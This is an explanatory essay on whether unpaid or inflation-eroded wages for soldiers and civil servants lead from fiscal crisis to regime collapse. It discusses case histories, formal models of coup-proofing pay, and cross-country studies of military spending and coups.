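# Unpaid soldiers and civil servants as the channel from fiscal crisis to regime collapse

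## How unpaid wages are supposed to bring down a regime

A ruler governs through state agents, the armed and civilian employees who work for wages. The coercive forces (soldiers, police, presidential guards and secret services) enforce the ruler's orders, while tax collectors, teachers and clerks do the rest of the government's work. In one long-standing account of how regimes fall, wages stop or lose their value when a state can no longer raise the money it has promised to spend. State agents then stop doing what the ruler wants, and the ruler falls because nobody remains to defend the palace or run the offices.

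The sociologist Jack Goldstone traced early modern revolutions to governments that could no longer collect taxes or support their officials and elites (summarized in Guseinov, Ustyuzhanin and Korotayev, *Fiscal Capacity and Revolutionary Destabilization*, 2026). The political scientist Eva Bellin applied this idea to modern dictatorships in *The Robustness of Authoritarianism in the Middle East* (2004). When an army cannot pay its recruits and the security forces cannot count on arms and ammunition, Bellin wrote, "the coercive apparatus disintegrates from within". Her examples came from sub-Saharan Africa, where long fiscal crises had left soldiers unpaid and equipment decaying. The weakness of the armed forces gave protesters room to demand democracy.

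The historical evidence for the claim is mixed. In Zaire, unpaid soldiers mutinied in 1991 and 1993, and the regime collapsed in 1997. Russia in the 1990s and Lebanon since 2019 also let state wages go unpaid or lose their value, but neither regime collapsed.

### The causal chain

The argument has four steps. Revenue falls. The government then pays soldiers and officials late, or in money that buys less. They change their behaviour in response, and the ruler loses power or the state itself stops working. The ruler can survive if any of these steps fails to occur.

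A government that loses revenue can keep paying its army by making others bear the loss. Bellin reports that Egypt raised its military budget by 22% in the same year that it signed an agreement with the International Monetary Fund requiring it to cut subsidies on basic goods by 14%. Algeria kept paying its army through a civil war that ravaged the economy, because it still had income from oil and gas.

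The chain can also break after soldiers have revolted. Soldiers in Côte d'Ivoire mutinied four times in 2017, mostly over bonuses. *Mutiny in Africa, 1950-2018* (Schiel, Powell and Faulkner 2021) describes how the government ended the revolts by promising about 8,500 men the equivalent of $19,000 each, nearly fourteen times the country's annual output per head. This cost at least $150 million, a heavy expense for a small economy when cocoa prices had collapsed, but the government survived.

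### How a government meets its payroll

Wages fall due every month, however much money the treasury has. Governments pay them from taxes (including customs duties), oil, gas and mineral sales, loans and foreign aid. Tax receipts fall when trade and output fall, and resource income rises and falls with world prices. Lenders stop lending when they doubt they will be repaid, and a foreign patron can end its aid for its own reasons. When all of these sources fall short, governments can create money.

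Political scientists use "rent" for income, such as oil revenue or strategic aid, that a government receives without taxing its own people. At the time of Bellin's article, the Saudi state earned more than $30 billion a year from oil, and Egypt received about $2 billion a year from the United States. A government with such income can pay its forces first even when the wider economy does badly.

Borrowing postpones a shortfall and can enlarge it. Guseinov and colleagues point out that poor countries often owe debts in foreign currency at high interest, so a fall in the value of their own currency can quickly turn into a fiscal crisis. A government can also create money without a lender's consent, but the real resources it gains this way, known as seigniorage, come from reducing the value of the money that everyone else, including soldiers, already holds.

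Sri Lanka went through the whole sequence. Its government cut taxes although public debt about equaled a year's economic output, then created large amounts of money to avoid cutting spending. Inflation and devaluation sped up until the country could not service its foreign debt, and it defaulted in April 2022. Crowds later stormed the president's residence and the president fled abroad, while the heads of the security forces did nothing to prevent it. Guseinov and colleagues describe people taking to the streets amid long power cuts and shortages of basic goods, but they mention no missed army payroll. A fiscal crisis can evidently topple a president without soldiers going unpaid.

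### Arrears and inflation

State employees can lose income through salary arrears, which are wages the state owes but has not paid. Inflation can also reduce their real pay, or what their wages can buy, even when they are paid on time. An article from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, attributes recent wage protests in countries from Kenya to South Africa to both problems. Some protesters wanted their arrears paid, while others wanted a raise to make up for higher prices.

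The two combine badly. If prices rise by a fraction *p* each month and a wage *W* arrives *n* months late, it buys only what

*W* / (1 + *p*)^*n*

would have bought on the day it fell due. Take a wage of 100, three months late, with prices rising 50% a month, the rate at which economists conventionally begin to speak of hyperinflation. Prices have multiplied by 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or 3.375, and 100 divided by 3.375 is 29.6. The soldier receives every banknote the state owed and has still lost about 70% of the wage. With prices rising 5% a month, the same delay would cost about 14%.

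At 50% monthly inflation, a government that pays on time but freezes wages for three months does the same harm as one that pays three months late, since a payment of 100 then buys what about 30 bought before. Depending on inflation, three months of arrears can therefore be anything from a nuisance to near-destitution, and paying them in full may restore very little of the lost purchasing power. Delay also saves the treasury money, which is a strong temptation when cash is short. At the same inflation rate, paying a wage three months late takes less than a third of the real resources that paying it on time would have taken.

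### What unpaid soldiers and officials do

A mutiny is collective insubordination by serving troops for goals other than taking power. Schiel and colleagues apply this definition strictly, excluding police, veterans and soldiers who abandon the army. Mutineers usually want publicity. According to The Monkey Cage's *The events in Ivory Coast last week were a textbook case* (2017), they typically break into an armoury, occupy road junctions or an airport, take hostages and call the media, and most mutinies involve no direct violence. A demand for wages implies that the soldiers still want the state to exist as their employer. The Armed Conflict Location and Event Data Project, which catalogues political violence, told Schiel and colleagues that it treats wage demands as a sign that mutineers see themselves as servants of the state rather than rebels.

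*Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (Powell and Thyne, 2011) defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other state insiders to unseat the chief executive, and counts it as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. The fall of the Ugandan dictator Idi Amin in 1979 was not a coup under this definition, because the Tanzanian army drove him out.

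A mutiny can turn into a coup. In December 1999, about 50 soldiers in Abidjan protested over unpaid bonuses from a peacekeeping mission. Negotiations failed, and the protest became a coup against President Henri Konan Bédié. In Sierra Leone in 1992, enlisted men left the front for the capital believing they were going to mutiny over their hardships, but officers among them later said the mutiny was a ruse to recruit them for a coup. Only eight of the 159 African mutinies that Schiel and colleagues counted between 1950 and 2018, or 5%, grew into successful or failed coups. They warn that news reports miss some mutinies, and Powell has since announced an update with more than 100 additional cases. The true share is probably below 5%, since journalists are unlikely to overlook a mutiny that ends in a coup.

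Defection means leaving the ruler's side, whether by deserting, joining opponents or openly refusing orders, though usage varies a good deal. Dworschak (2020), in *Jumping on the Bandwagon*, uses the word only for soldiers who leave the army and openly rebel against it. Gates, Dahl and Nygård (2016), in *Standing Idly by during the Revolution*, also include shirking, which is staying in post while doing little or none of the work, as when police watch a demonstration they have orders to break up. How researchers define defection affects their findings. Dahl, Rivera Celestino and Gates (2025), in *Disaggregating Defection*, attribute the mixed evidence on defection during protests partly to measures that combine different kinds of disloyalty.

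Predation is the use of a state post, uniform or weapon to take money or goods from the public. A soldier who charges drivers at a roadblock replaces his missing wage and may have good reason to stay in the army. Senior officers can have larger outside incomes. Bellin notes that generals in Iraq and Syria commonly turned their units into personal economic fiefdoms. Predation and shirking seldom get the news coverage that a mutiny or coup does, so a researcher who counts only mutinies and coups will miss much of what unpaid soldiers and civil servants do.

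### Regime collapse and state collapse

A regime collapses when the ruling group loses power, whether or not the state's institutions survive. The death or removal of one ruler is not enough. After assassins killed President Anwar Sadat of Egypt, Hosni Mubarak, a member of the same inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes, Wright and Frantz, in *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (2014), found that about 45% of leadership changes in autocracies since the Second World War also ended the regime.

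State collapse is the failure of the army, police and administration themselves. Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2020), in *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions*, count a state as collapsed only if it has no significant capacity to make binding rules, control violence or collect taxes for at least six consecutive months. They identify 15 cases between 1960 and 2007. A regime can fall without the state collapsing, as in Tunisia in 2011, when President Zine Ben Ali fled and the military and civilian elites who had supported the old order cooperated in a move towards democracy. By contrast, *Posing the problem of state collapse*, GSDRC's summary of a study of African cases, describes regimes whose overthrow brought down the whole state structure.

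Unpaid wages could plausibly lead to either outcome, but the evidence for state collapse requires more care to interpret. Lambach and colleagues define state collapse partly by an inability to collect taxes, so a finding that revenue fell just before a state collapsed may partly follow from the definition.

### Rival explanations

Soldiers abandon rulers for reasons other than money, and several of those reasons tend to appear alongside missed wages.

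Lost foreign backing is the hardest cause to separate from unpaid wages. When the Soviet Union stopped guaranteeing the governments of eastern Europe, and when cold war patrons cut military aid to Africa, rulers lost income and protection together. Bellin describes the result as both an existential and a financial crisis. When soldiers went unpaid after a patron left, a historian still has to work out whether they gave up because of the missing money or because they expected no outside help.

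Military defeat can destroy an army that has been paid on time, and a losing war also drains the treasury. Nationalism may lead a conscript to refuse to fire on people of the same nation, or to transfer loyalty to a new state that claims it, and timely pay would not change either decision.

The pay explanation overlaps with anger at corrupt officers. If commanders steal the wages, soldiers go hungry even though the treasury has paid, and the problem is corruption in the chain of command. Pay may also be only one of several complaints. A 2021 article by Jaclyn Johnson, excerpted in *Military mutinies and defections* (2024), lists better pay among mutineers' aims, along with fewer orders to repress civilians, less tribalism in the army and new commanders.

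Soldiers may also change sides because they expect the government to lose. Dworschak reviews research on this behavior, known as bandwagoning. An ally's refusal to help can create that expectation, as when the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev stayed out of the East German crisis of 1989. A missed payday might do the same if soldiers take it as a sign that the government will soon fall. Wages would then matter chiefly as a signal, and late payment could do more damage to a shaky regime than to one that everybody expects to last.

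Mass protest belongs on the list too. Iran's army still had the physical means to crush the 1979 revolution, but many soldiers would not shoot at unarmed crowds. Bellin concludes that none of the conditions in the article, including poor fiscal health, is necessary or sufficient for the coercive forces to give way. Lambach and colleagues likewise find no single necessary condition for state collapse. Fiscal strength still seems to matter. Good Authority's *Why the modest harvest of the Arab Spring* argues that whether regimes survived the Arab uprisings that began in December 2010 depended on the rents and repressive capacity they already had. That supports Bellin's broad argument, but it does not separate the effect of wages from that of the other things rents can buy.

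### Five questions for a case history

A historian can test the claim in a single case by asking:

1. What cut the revenue? A fall in the world price of an export can start the chain. If rebels have already seized the customs posts, the regime's collapse may be causing the shortfall.
2. Whose pay failed, and for how long? A presidential guard with full pockets can protect a ruler whose teachers have gone unpaid for a year.
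3. What did the soldiers and officials do? Mutiny, coup, defection, shirking and predation threaten a ruler in different ways.
4. What else was happening? Each rival explanation needs checking against the dates.
5. Would the ruler probably have survived if the state had paid the wages?

The fifth question is the hardest because it concerns events that never happened. Payment might well have sent the soldiers in Abidjan back to barracks in December 1999, as it did in 2017, but no one can know whether other officers would then have moved against Bédié a few months later. The case also shows why the first question matters, since a government can withhold a peacekeeping bonus without being short of money.

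### What each kind of evidence can show

A theorist can use a formal model to work out when it would be rational for a soldier to stop obeying and how that choice depends on what other soldiers will do. The model doesn't show whether real soldiers behave this way.

Cross-country statistics cover many regimes, including those that survived, but researchers rarely have data on whether wages were paid, so they use substitutes. Guseinov and colleagues use public debt, and find that in poorer countries higher debt goes with a greater likelihood of armed revolution. For unarmed revolutions, they find no significant difference between poorer and richer countries. They suggest that debt makes it harder for a poor state to fund its army. This is plausible, but the debt figures would be the same if soldiers had been paid in full and something else had caused the revolt.

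The choice of which outcomes to count can also reverse a study's conclusion. Adam Przeworski and co-authors concluded that economic crises do not destabilise dictatorships. Geddes and colleagues object that Przeworski's team counted only the dictatorships that gave way to democracy and missed those that fell to another dictatorship. Gaps in the data add a further bias. Lambach and colleagues note that countries with weak administrations produce the poorest statistics, and those countries are also the most likely to miss a payroll.

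Payroll experiments can isolate how pay affects the people who receive it, but researchers can't run an experiment to test whether withholding pay brings down a regime. Interviews can help researchers learn about motives that budgets don't record, but people may misremember their reasons or change them to protect their self-respect, as when a deserter finds it easier to admit to being unpaid than to being afraid.

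Case histories can show whether the wages stopped before the soldiers left. But a historian who studies only collapses will find unpaid soldiers in many of them and learn nothing about how often unpaid soldiers stay. Learning that requires also studying countries where wages went unpaid and the regime survived. Budget records can show whom a government chose to pay when it could not pay everyone, but they record what the treasury released, and much less may have reached the barracks.

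## What formal models say about buying obedience

Any army strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove one. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma. *The Guardianship Dilemma* (McMahon and Slantchev 2015) cites a count in which coups caused more than two-thirds of the unconstitutional changes of leader in dictatorships between 1945 and 2002. A ruler can keep the army weak, but this exposes the regime to rebels and invaders. The alternative is to pay soldiers an efficiency wage, which is more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they have something to lose by misbehaving. Economists have built formal models of how high that wage must be and when a ruler will fail to pay it.

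### The wage that prevents a coup

Acemoglu, Ticchi and Vindigni (2010), in *A Theory of Military Dictatorships*, imagine a country with a rich elite, poorer citizens, and soldiers recruited from among the citizens. The elite start in power. They fear democracy because the majority would tax them to pay for public services. Each period runs as follows:

1. The elite decide whether to build an army. If they do not, the country becomes a democracy.
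2. If they do, they announce a tax rate and a military wage.
3. The army decides whether to attempt a coup. A successful coup leads to permanent military rule, and a failed one to democracy.
4. If there is no coup, the army decides whether to repress the citizens. Repression sometimes fails, and a democratic government then takes over with the army still in place.
5. The elite pay the wage only if the army has carried out the repression and has not attempted a coup.

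Soldiers stay loyal if the wage is at least

*w* = *β* × [*γM* + (1 − *γ*)*a*].

Here *γ* is the probability that a coup succeeds, *M* is the wage soldiers would pay themselves if they ran the country and spent all its taxes on the army, and *a* is what they would get as civilians in a democracy. The discount factor *β*, between 0 and 1, is the weight soldiers give to income that arrives one period later. Suppose *M* is 100, *a* is 20, *γ* is 0.5 and *β* is 0.9. The elite must then pay soldiers 0.9 × (0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20), or 54 a period.

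Acemoglu and colleagues find that the elite can always raise enough tax to pay this wage. If repression usually succeeds, they build an army and pay it properly. If repression usually fails, they build no army and accept democracy. In the basic model they never build an army and then underpay it. In an extension where the elite are safe from coups some of the time, they may pay the soldiers nothing and risk a coup.

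A new democracy that inherits the army has a much harder time buying its loyalty. The democracy has no use for a force built for repression, so the soldiers expect to be disbanded next period. With the numbers above, a coup is worth 540 to each soldier over the long run, while civilian life from the next period onwards is worth 180. The government would have to pay each soldier the difference, 360, at once, but it can raise at most 100 per soldier. The elite could buy the same loyalty for 54 a period because the soldiers knew it would keep needing them.

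McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a democracy is so helpless. They argue that no government can disband an army overnight, so the continuing threat of a coup should give the government enough reason to keep wages high. This objection is stronger the longer disbanding takes, because the government has to keep the soldiers content throughout.

### A permanent fall in revenue and a bad year

Acemoglu and colleagues do not model a fiscal crisis, but their condition implies that if the whole economy shrank by a fifth for good, the elite could still pay soldiers enough to prevent a coup at the old tax rate. Tax revenue, civilian incomes and the spoils of a coup would all shrink by a fifth, and so would the wage needed to prevent one. Income from natural resources gives rulers more money for the army, but it also gives soldiers more to gain from a coup.

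A temporary shortfall is more dangerous. Suppose the elite can pay only 40 this period instead of 54, and everyone expects normal revenue to return. The wage has fallen but the long-run value of running the country has not, so the soldiers prefer a coup. Keefer (2010), in *Why follow the leader*, describes a similar argument by Sylvain Chassang and Gerard Padró i Miquel that a temporary economic shock makes civil war more likely because it lowers what people can earn in peacetime by more than it lowers the value of winning.

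Soldiers may also hesitate to take over a state in serious trouble. In McMahon and Slantchev's model, a general who seizes power still has to defeat whatever enemy the ruler was facing. The general stays loyal if

*q* × (*p* − *b*) ≤ *c*,

where *q* is the chance of defeating that enemy, *p* is the chance that the coup succeeds, *b* is what the general already enjoys under the ruler (on a scale where ruling in person is worth 1) and *c* is the cost of attempting a coup. Let *p* be 0.75, *b* 0.4 and *c* 0.1. Against a weak enemy that the general would beat three times in four, the left side is 0.26 and a coup pays. Against a strong one that the general would beat only once in five, it is 0.07 and loyalty pays. An empty treasury could deter a coup in much the same way, since the new ruler would have to meet the same payroll. It would do nothing to stop soldiers from simply going home.

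### Why promised pay loses force

The elite in the example are 14 short this period. They could cover this by promising an extra 15.6 next period, which is worth 14 today at a discount factor of 0.9. Salary arrears are therefore harmless in principle if the ruler repays them with interest and the soldiers believe he will. If the soldiers think there is only an even chance of getting the money, the extra promise has to double to 31. At one chance in four it has to be 62, which brings next period's pay to 116 with the usual 54 included, more than the 100 per soldier that the treasury can raise.

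Belief in future pay is also central to *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* (Besley and Robinson 2010), which models a civilian government and an army over two periods. The government chooses the army's size and pay, and the army chooses whether to seize power. The army stays loyal if the pay it expects is worth at least as much as its chance of ruling. According to a summary in *Regime Spoiler or Regime Pawn* (Amegashie 2014), a government that can commit to the second period's wage pays an efficiency wage, while one that cannot builds a small army that is too weak to take over.

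McMahon and Slantchev point out that no coup ever happens in this model, because the government foresees the danger and keeps the army small. The model therefore cannot explain actual coups. A fiscal crisis that the government did not foresee might explain them. A government that built a large army when money was plentiful can then have more soldiers than it can credibly promise to pay, and it may not be able to dismiss them safely.

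Soldiers have two reasons to doubt a promise of future pay. The ruler may fall before the money is due, or may survive and keep it. Myerson (2008), in *The Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State*, examines both. Myerson's ruler relies on captains who must fight whenever a challenger appears, and the least they will accept each year is

*y* = *c*(*δ* + *λ*) / *p*,

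where *c* is what a battle costs a captain, *δ* is the rate at which captains discount future income, *λ* is the average number of challenges a year and *p* is the chance of winning each one. Take a battle cost of 10 and a discount rate of 5%. If a challenger comes every five years and the ruler wins 80% of the time, about 3 a year is enough. If challengers come every year and the odds are even, the captains want 21. The price of loyalty thus rises almost sevenfold as the ruler's position weakens, which is often when money is shortest.

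Myerson also argues that a ruler who deals with each supporter separately is tempted to stop paying some of them, since the others will not find out. Supporters know this, so such a ruler can recruit only a limited number. A ruler does better with a court where supporters meet and compare grievances. If the ruler cheats one of them, they can all switch to what Myerson calls the "distrustful equilibrium", in which nobody expects to be paid and nobody fights. The ruler then keeps all the revenue, but only until the next challenger arrives and wins unopposed. Supporters can believe the ruler's promise to pay because the ruler fears this outcome.

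Soldiers who live together in barracks, like the members of Myerson's court, know at once when the pay has not come. This makes it hard for a ruler to cheat them one by one, but it also means a single missed payroll can destroy the trust of a whole garrison.

Keefer concludes that leaders whom nobody trusts have to pay soldiers on the spot, and at least what they could earn elsewhere, so these leaders depend entirely on the cash they control at the time. Renamo, a rebel movement in Mozambique, paid its fighters well while Rhodesia was funding it and turned to forced recruitment when that support declined. The Vietnamese communists were more trusted by their soldiers. Decades after the war, veterans and their children still had privileged access to jobs and housing.

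### What each soldier expects the others to do

Amegashie notes that these models of the military treat each group as a single decision-maker, which assumes that its members have already solved the problem of acting together. Real soldiers have to guess what other soldiers will do. Suppose the value of staying in the army is real pay multiplied by the regime's chance of survival, and the value of leaving is 40. A soldier with real pay of 100 stays if the regime has at least a 40% chance of survival. If prices double, real pay falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 80%. With real pay of 30, the soldier would leave even if the regime were certain to survive.

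Now suppose the regime fines deserters 30. It can collect the fine only if it survives, so the expected penalty is 30 times its chance of survival.

| Real pay | Lowest chance of survival at which a soldier stays | Same, with a fine of 30 for desertion |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 40% | 31% |
| 50 | 80% | 50% |
| 30 | None | 67% |

Punishment can therefore hold an army that pay alone would lose, but it weakens as doubts about the regime grow. The expected fine is 27 when survival is 90% likely and only 6 when it is 20% likely. Military police who shoot deserters on the spot are a stronger deterrent, but they also need wages and have to make the same guess about the regime's future. The regime's enemies can also punish soldiers. If they would impose a loss of 20 on those who stayed until the end, the threshold for a soldier earning 100 rises from 40% to 50%, leaving the fine aside.

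The regime's chance of survival depends in turn on how many soldiers stay. Suppose for simplicity that this chance equals the share who stay, so a regime that keeps 70% of its soldiers has a 70% chance of surviving. With pay of 100 and no fine, each soldier stays as long as they expect at least 40% of the army to stay. With pay of 50, a believable rumour that a quarter of the army is leaving would make everyone leave. Soldiers' expectations that the army will hold or collapse are self-fulfilling, and a pay cut makes the expectation that it will hold much easier to upset.

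The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why revolutions take almost everyone by surprise. People hide their dislike of a regime while opposition looks dangerous, and show it once enough others have done so. Suppose that in a unit of ten soldiers, the first will desert whatever happens, the second once one has gone, the third once two have gone, and so on. All ten leave. If the second soldier instead waited for two desertions, only the first would leave. An observer could hardly tell these two units apart beforehand, and a slightly smaller wage could make the second soldier willing to leave after one desertion, so that all ten go.

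Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014) treats a coup as a coordination problem in which soldiers mostly want to avoid fighting one another and to finish on the winning side, so they back whichever side they expect to win. Plotters therefore try to seize a radio station early and announce that they have already won. On this account, pay may help explain why some soldiers start a coup, but it matters much less to whether the rest of the army goes along. Civilian officials can face a similar problem, and Steven Solnick likened the behaviour of Soviet officials to a bank run.

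A missed payday can set off such a run because each soldier knows that the money has not come and that the others know it too. Inflation erodes pay more gradually and gives soldiers no obvious day on which to act together.

### Leaving, complaining, shirking and preying

Soldiers who stay in the army do not necessarily obey orders. Amegashie distinguishes between paying an army enough to keep it from staging a coup and paying it enough to defend the ruler against a revolt. A ruler can do the first without doing the second. Amegashie suggests that Egypt's army would probably not have removed President Hosni Mubarak on its own initiative in 2011, but it chose not to use force when millions of people rose against him.

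In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman argued that people in a declining organization can leave (exit) or complain (voice). Loyalty makes them put off leaving, which gives complaints more time to work. A soldier exits by deserting or joining the rebels, and a mutiny over wages is a forceful kind of voice. In *Working, Shirking, and Sabotage* (1997), John Brehm and Scott Gates studied how American public employees who stay in their jobs choose between working, doing very little, and undermining the policy they are supposed to carry out. They concluded that employees' own attitudes and those of their colleagues influence this choice more than supervision does.

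Predation can keep soldiers in the army when their wages alone would not. If the regime has an 80% chance of survival, the earlier soldier's real pay of 30 is worth only 24, well below the 40 available elsewhere. But if the soldier can also take 35 from drivers at a roadblock, staying is worth 59. The soldier collects this money on the spot, so doubts about the regime do not reduce its value. With takings of 45, staying would be worthwhile even without a wage.

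Putting these ideas together suggests when unpaid state agents will do what:

- They defect when they have somewhere better to go, or when they expect the regime to fall and its enemies to punish those who stayed.
- They mutiny or strike when the job would be worth keeping if the government paid, they think it can find the money, and they are able to act together.
- They shirk when the post still brings a small wage, a house or a pension, but they have little to extort and nobody checks their work. A teacher may keep the job and drive a taxi in the afternoons.
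- They prey on the public when the post gives them power over people with money, as it does for customs officers, traffic police and soldiers on a trade route.

Supervision is unlikely to stop unpaid soldiers from looting, since their supervisors need money too. Keefer reports that officers in the Democratic Republic of Congo were embezzling as much as half of their soldiers' salaries shortly before the 2006 elections. A commander who steals his soldiers' pay is badly placed to punish them for robbing drivers. Keefer also attributes to Gates the argument that leaders become more tolerant of looting when they cannot easily stop their soldiers from shirking.

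### How predation preserves an army that cannot fight

A ruler with no money can keep an army at no cost to the treasury by letting soldiers live off the public. But the soldiers then stay for the money they take at roadblocks. If the ruler orders the soldier with takings of 45 and no wage to the front, where there is no traffic to tax, staying becomes worth nothing and leaving is still worth 40. The same order threatens the income of any commander who takes a share. Such an army can keep its numbers for years and then dissolve within days of meeting an enemy.

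Predation also deprives the army of information, because civilians whom soldiers have robbed have little reason to tell them where the enemy is. Keefer cites broad agreement among insurgents and the generals who fight them that such information is the main reason popular support matters.

Poor discipline could make soldiers both loot and fight badly, even when they are paid. In Sierra Leone, Macartan Humphreys and Jeremy Weinstein found that units with more drunkenness and internal conflict preyed more on civilians. Keefer argues that rulers sometimes create this indiscipline by keeping units apart and interfering with promotions so that officers cannot organize a coup.

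### Predictions

The models yield several predictions that researchers could check:

- Sudden, temporary shortfalls should cause more coups than slow decline, because the spoils of power stay large while current pay falls.
- The same arrears should do more damage when people already doubt that the regime will last.
- A payroll missed across the whole army on one day should be more dangerous than the same sum withheld from scattered units at different times.
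- Soldiers should mutiny for wages where they think the government has money, and desert or turn to predation where they think it has none.
- Unpaid customs officers and police should stay in their posts longer than unpaid clerks.
- Armies that live by predation should lose few men until somebody attacks them, and then lose most of them quickly.

The number of people a ruler has to satisfy should also matter. *Coups* (2025) extends selectorate theory, which explains politics by the size of the "winning coalition" whose support keeps a leader in power. It identifies small and intermediate coalitions as risky and finds that coups are most likely near the size at which members benefit least from belonging.

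### What the models leave out

Most of this arithmetic assumes soldiers care only about money and staying alive. Belief in a cause can take the place of wages. If serving the regime is worth 20 to a soldier in itself, a soldier with real pay of 30 will stay when survival is 67% likely, so conviction has the same effect here as the fine for desertion. Keefer warns that a small, poor force that trusts its leaders may fight better than a large, well-funded one that does not, a difference researchers will miss if they measure an army's strength by its budget.

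Ethnic ties can make a leader's promises easier to believe. The National Resistance Army, a Ugandan rebel movement, had no ready source of cash and could only promise its fighters rewards after victory. It recruited first from its leaders' own ethnic group, whose members had more reason to trust them. Shared ethnicity can also make leaving more dangerous if soldiers expect the other side to take revenge on their whole community, so they may keep fighting even when unpaid.

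Rulers may also choose to pay soldiers poorly. Around 2006, top officers in the Congolese army earned about $80 a month while government ministers earned nearly $4,000. Keefer suggests that the ruler may have underfunded the army because a stronger one could have overthrown him. If so, fear of a coup caused the low pay, and a researcher who found low pay and coup attempts together could easily get the causation backwards. Such a pay gap can also anger officers. The models leave out that anger. In them, each soldier compares the wage only with their own alternatives, so an officer earning $80 would make the same decision whatever ministers earned.

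## What cross-country statistics show about military pay, coups and mutinies

If poorly paid soldiers are more likely to turn on a ruler, countries that spend more on their armed forces should have fewer coups. Economists and political scientists have tested this on records of coups since 1950, mostly using the military budget as a stand-in for wages.

The strongest support comes from the economist Gabriel Leon's *Loyalty for Sale?* (2014), which covers successful and failed coups in 153 countries between 1963 and 1999. Its main estimate, as summarized by a colleague in Econlib (2016), is that a rise of one standard deviation (a measure of how widely spending typically varies) in the share of national income that goes to the military lowers the average chance of a coup in a five-year period from 18% to 8%. That is equivalent to a fall from about 3.9% a year to 1.7%.

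Leon compares each country with its own average over time, which avoids mistaking lasting differences between countries, such as colonial history, for effects of the budget. Poor countries have more coups than rich ones, but in Leon's data this link disappears when each country is compared only with itself.

### Coups that raise budgets

Soldiers who seize power can give themselves more money, so coups affect budgets as well as being affected by them. Leon isolates the effect of coups on budgets by comparing successful coups with failed ones. Because success depends partly on luck, countries where a coup failed give a rough idea of what would have happened to the budget elsewhere if the plotters had lost. Military spending rose by roughly one percentage point of national income more after successful coups than after failed ones. This difference came entirely from coups against dictatorships.

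In *Coups d'état and Defense Spending*, Bove and Nisticò built an artificial twin for each country that had a coup, using a combination of other countries, and compared military spending in the two after the coup. Successful coups led to large increases. Where spending stayed the same or fell, the coup had often set off a move to democracy.

Soldiers evidently gain from taking power, so money is a plausible motive for coups, but this does not establish that low military spending provokes them. To test that, Leon compares a country's budget with the coups that followed. However, a government may cut military spending during a recession or a quarrel with its generals, and either could lead to a coup even without the cut.

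Turkey's failed coup of July 2016 followed a sharp fall in military spending as a share of national income over the preceding years, as Leon's result would predict. But Leon also told Econlib that President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had been appointing officers for loyalty instead of merit. Officers who resented this might have rebelled whatever they were paid.

### Why the studies disagree

Other studies of the same question have used similar data and reached different answers. *Military spending as a coup-proofing strategy* (Sabaté, Espuelas and Herranz-Loncán, 2017) reviews several of them, including work by Paul Collier and Anke Hoeffler that found an effect only in Africa. *Grand Extortion* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2006) is an earlier version of that work.

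| Study | Countries and years | Link between higher military spending and coups |
|---|---|---|
| Leon (2014) | 153 countries, 1963–1999 | Fewer coups |
| Powell (2012) | 143 countries, 1961–2000 | Fewer attempts where spending per head is higher, no significant link for total spending |
| Collier and Hoeffler | World, up to 2003, and Africa, 1960–2001 | No significant link worldwide, fewer successful coups in Africa |
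| Piplani and Talmadge (2016) | 158 countries, 1950–2010 | No significant link |
| Tusalem (2010) | 88 developing countries, 1970–1990 | No significant link |

Collier and Hoeffler offer an explanation for the African exception. Every extra officer is another potential plotter, so a government that fears a coup has reason to keep its army small. But officers can also threaten a coup to get more money, and the threat is worth more where coups are already likely. Suppose they threaten to raise the risk of a coup by a fraction *z* unless the government raises military spending by a fraction *t*. In a simplified form of Collier and Hoeffler's model, the government gives in if

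(*z* − *t*) × *r* ≥ *k* × *t*²,

where *r* is the harm the government expects from the existing coup risk and *k* is the cost of overspending on the army. The left side is the extra danger it faces by refusing. It includes *t* because a bigger army is itself a little more dangerous.

Suppose the officers can double the risk, so *z* is 1, and that *k* is also 1. They can extract a 27% pay rise in a country where *r* is 0.1, and a 62% rise where *r* is 1. The government may respond to a threat with a purge. If officers need the prospect of at least a 40% rise to take that chance, only those in the riskier country will make a threat.

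Collier and Hoeffler then estimated coup risk and military spending together. To isolate changes in spending unrelated to discontent among officers, they used the military spending of neighbouring countries, since governments tend to arm when their neighbours do. Worldwide, governments facing a higher coup risk spent less on the military when the risk was below about 9% a year, and more when it was above that. This threshold is high, since a country with average characteristics had a 1.57% risk of a successful coup each year.

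In Africa, governments responded to coup risk by spending more on their militaries. The extra spending reduced the number of successful coups, but had a weaker effect on failed attempts and on plots that were never carried out. Collier and Hoeffler conclude that many African armies were running a protection racket and that paying them worked. They also consider whether rulers were spending the money on presidential guards and other forces to counterbalance the army, but think this explanation fits poorly with the worldwide pattern, in which governments respond to coup risk by cutting military spending.

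Governments may spend more on the military because they fear a coup, which could help explain why the other studies disagree. The rulers in the greatest danger would then have some of the highest military budgets, and a simple comparison would make the spending look useless even if each payment had prevented a coup.

### Military budgets are not wages

Leon's spending figures include weapons as well as salaries. A small budget could leave both a general who wants new aircraft and a private who wants last month's wages dissatisfied, but only the private's complaint bears on the claim that missed pay brings rulers down. Collier and Hoeffler found that governments facing more coup risk employ fewer soldiers for a given budget, but they could not tell whether the money saved went to equipment or to higher pay for the remaining soldiers.

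The usual measures can even rise when pay falls or stays the same. Suppose a government spends 3% of national income on the military. If the economy shrinks by a fifth and the government cuts the military budget by a tenth, military spending rises to almost 3.4% of national income, although there is less money for the soldiers. Or suppose a government spends $100 million on 50,000 soldiers, or $2,000 each. If it dismisses 10,000 of them and keeps the budget the same, spending per soldier rises to $2,500 even if no one gets a raise.

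Annual budgets also miss salary arrears. If a government withholds wages from March to June and pays them all in July, the yearly total is the same as if it had paid on time. If it never pays them, the published budget may still show the money as allocated.

A researcher who uses such a rough substitute for pay may find no effect even if pay has a strong one, so the insignificant results in the table are weak evidence against the pay explanation. Leon's positive result may not reflect pay, since it would look the same if officers had rebelled for a larger army or better weapons.

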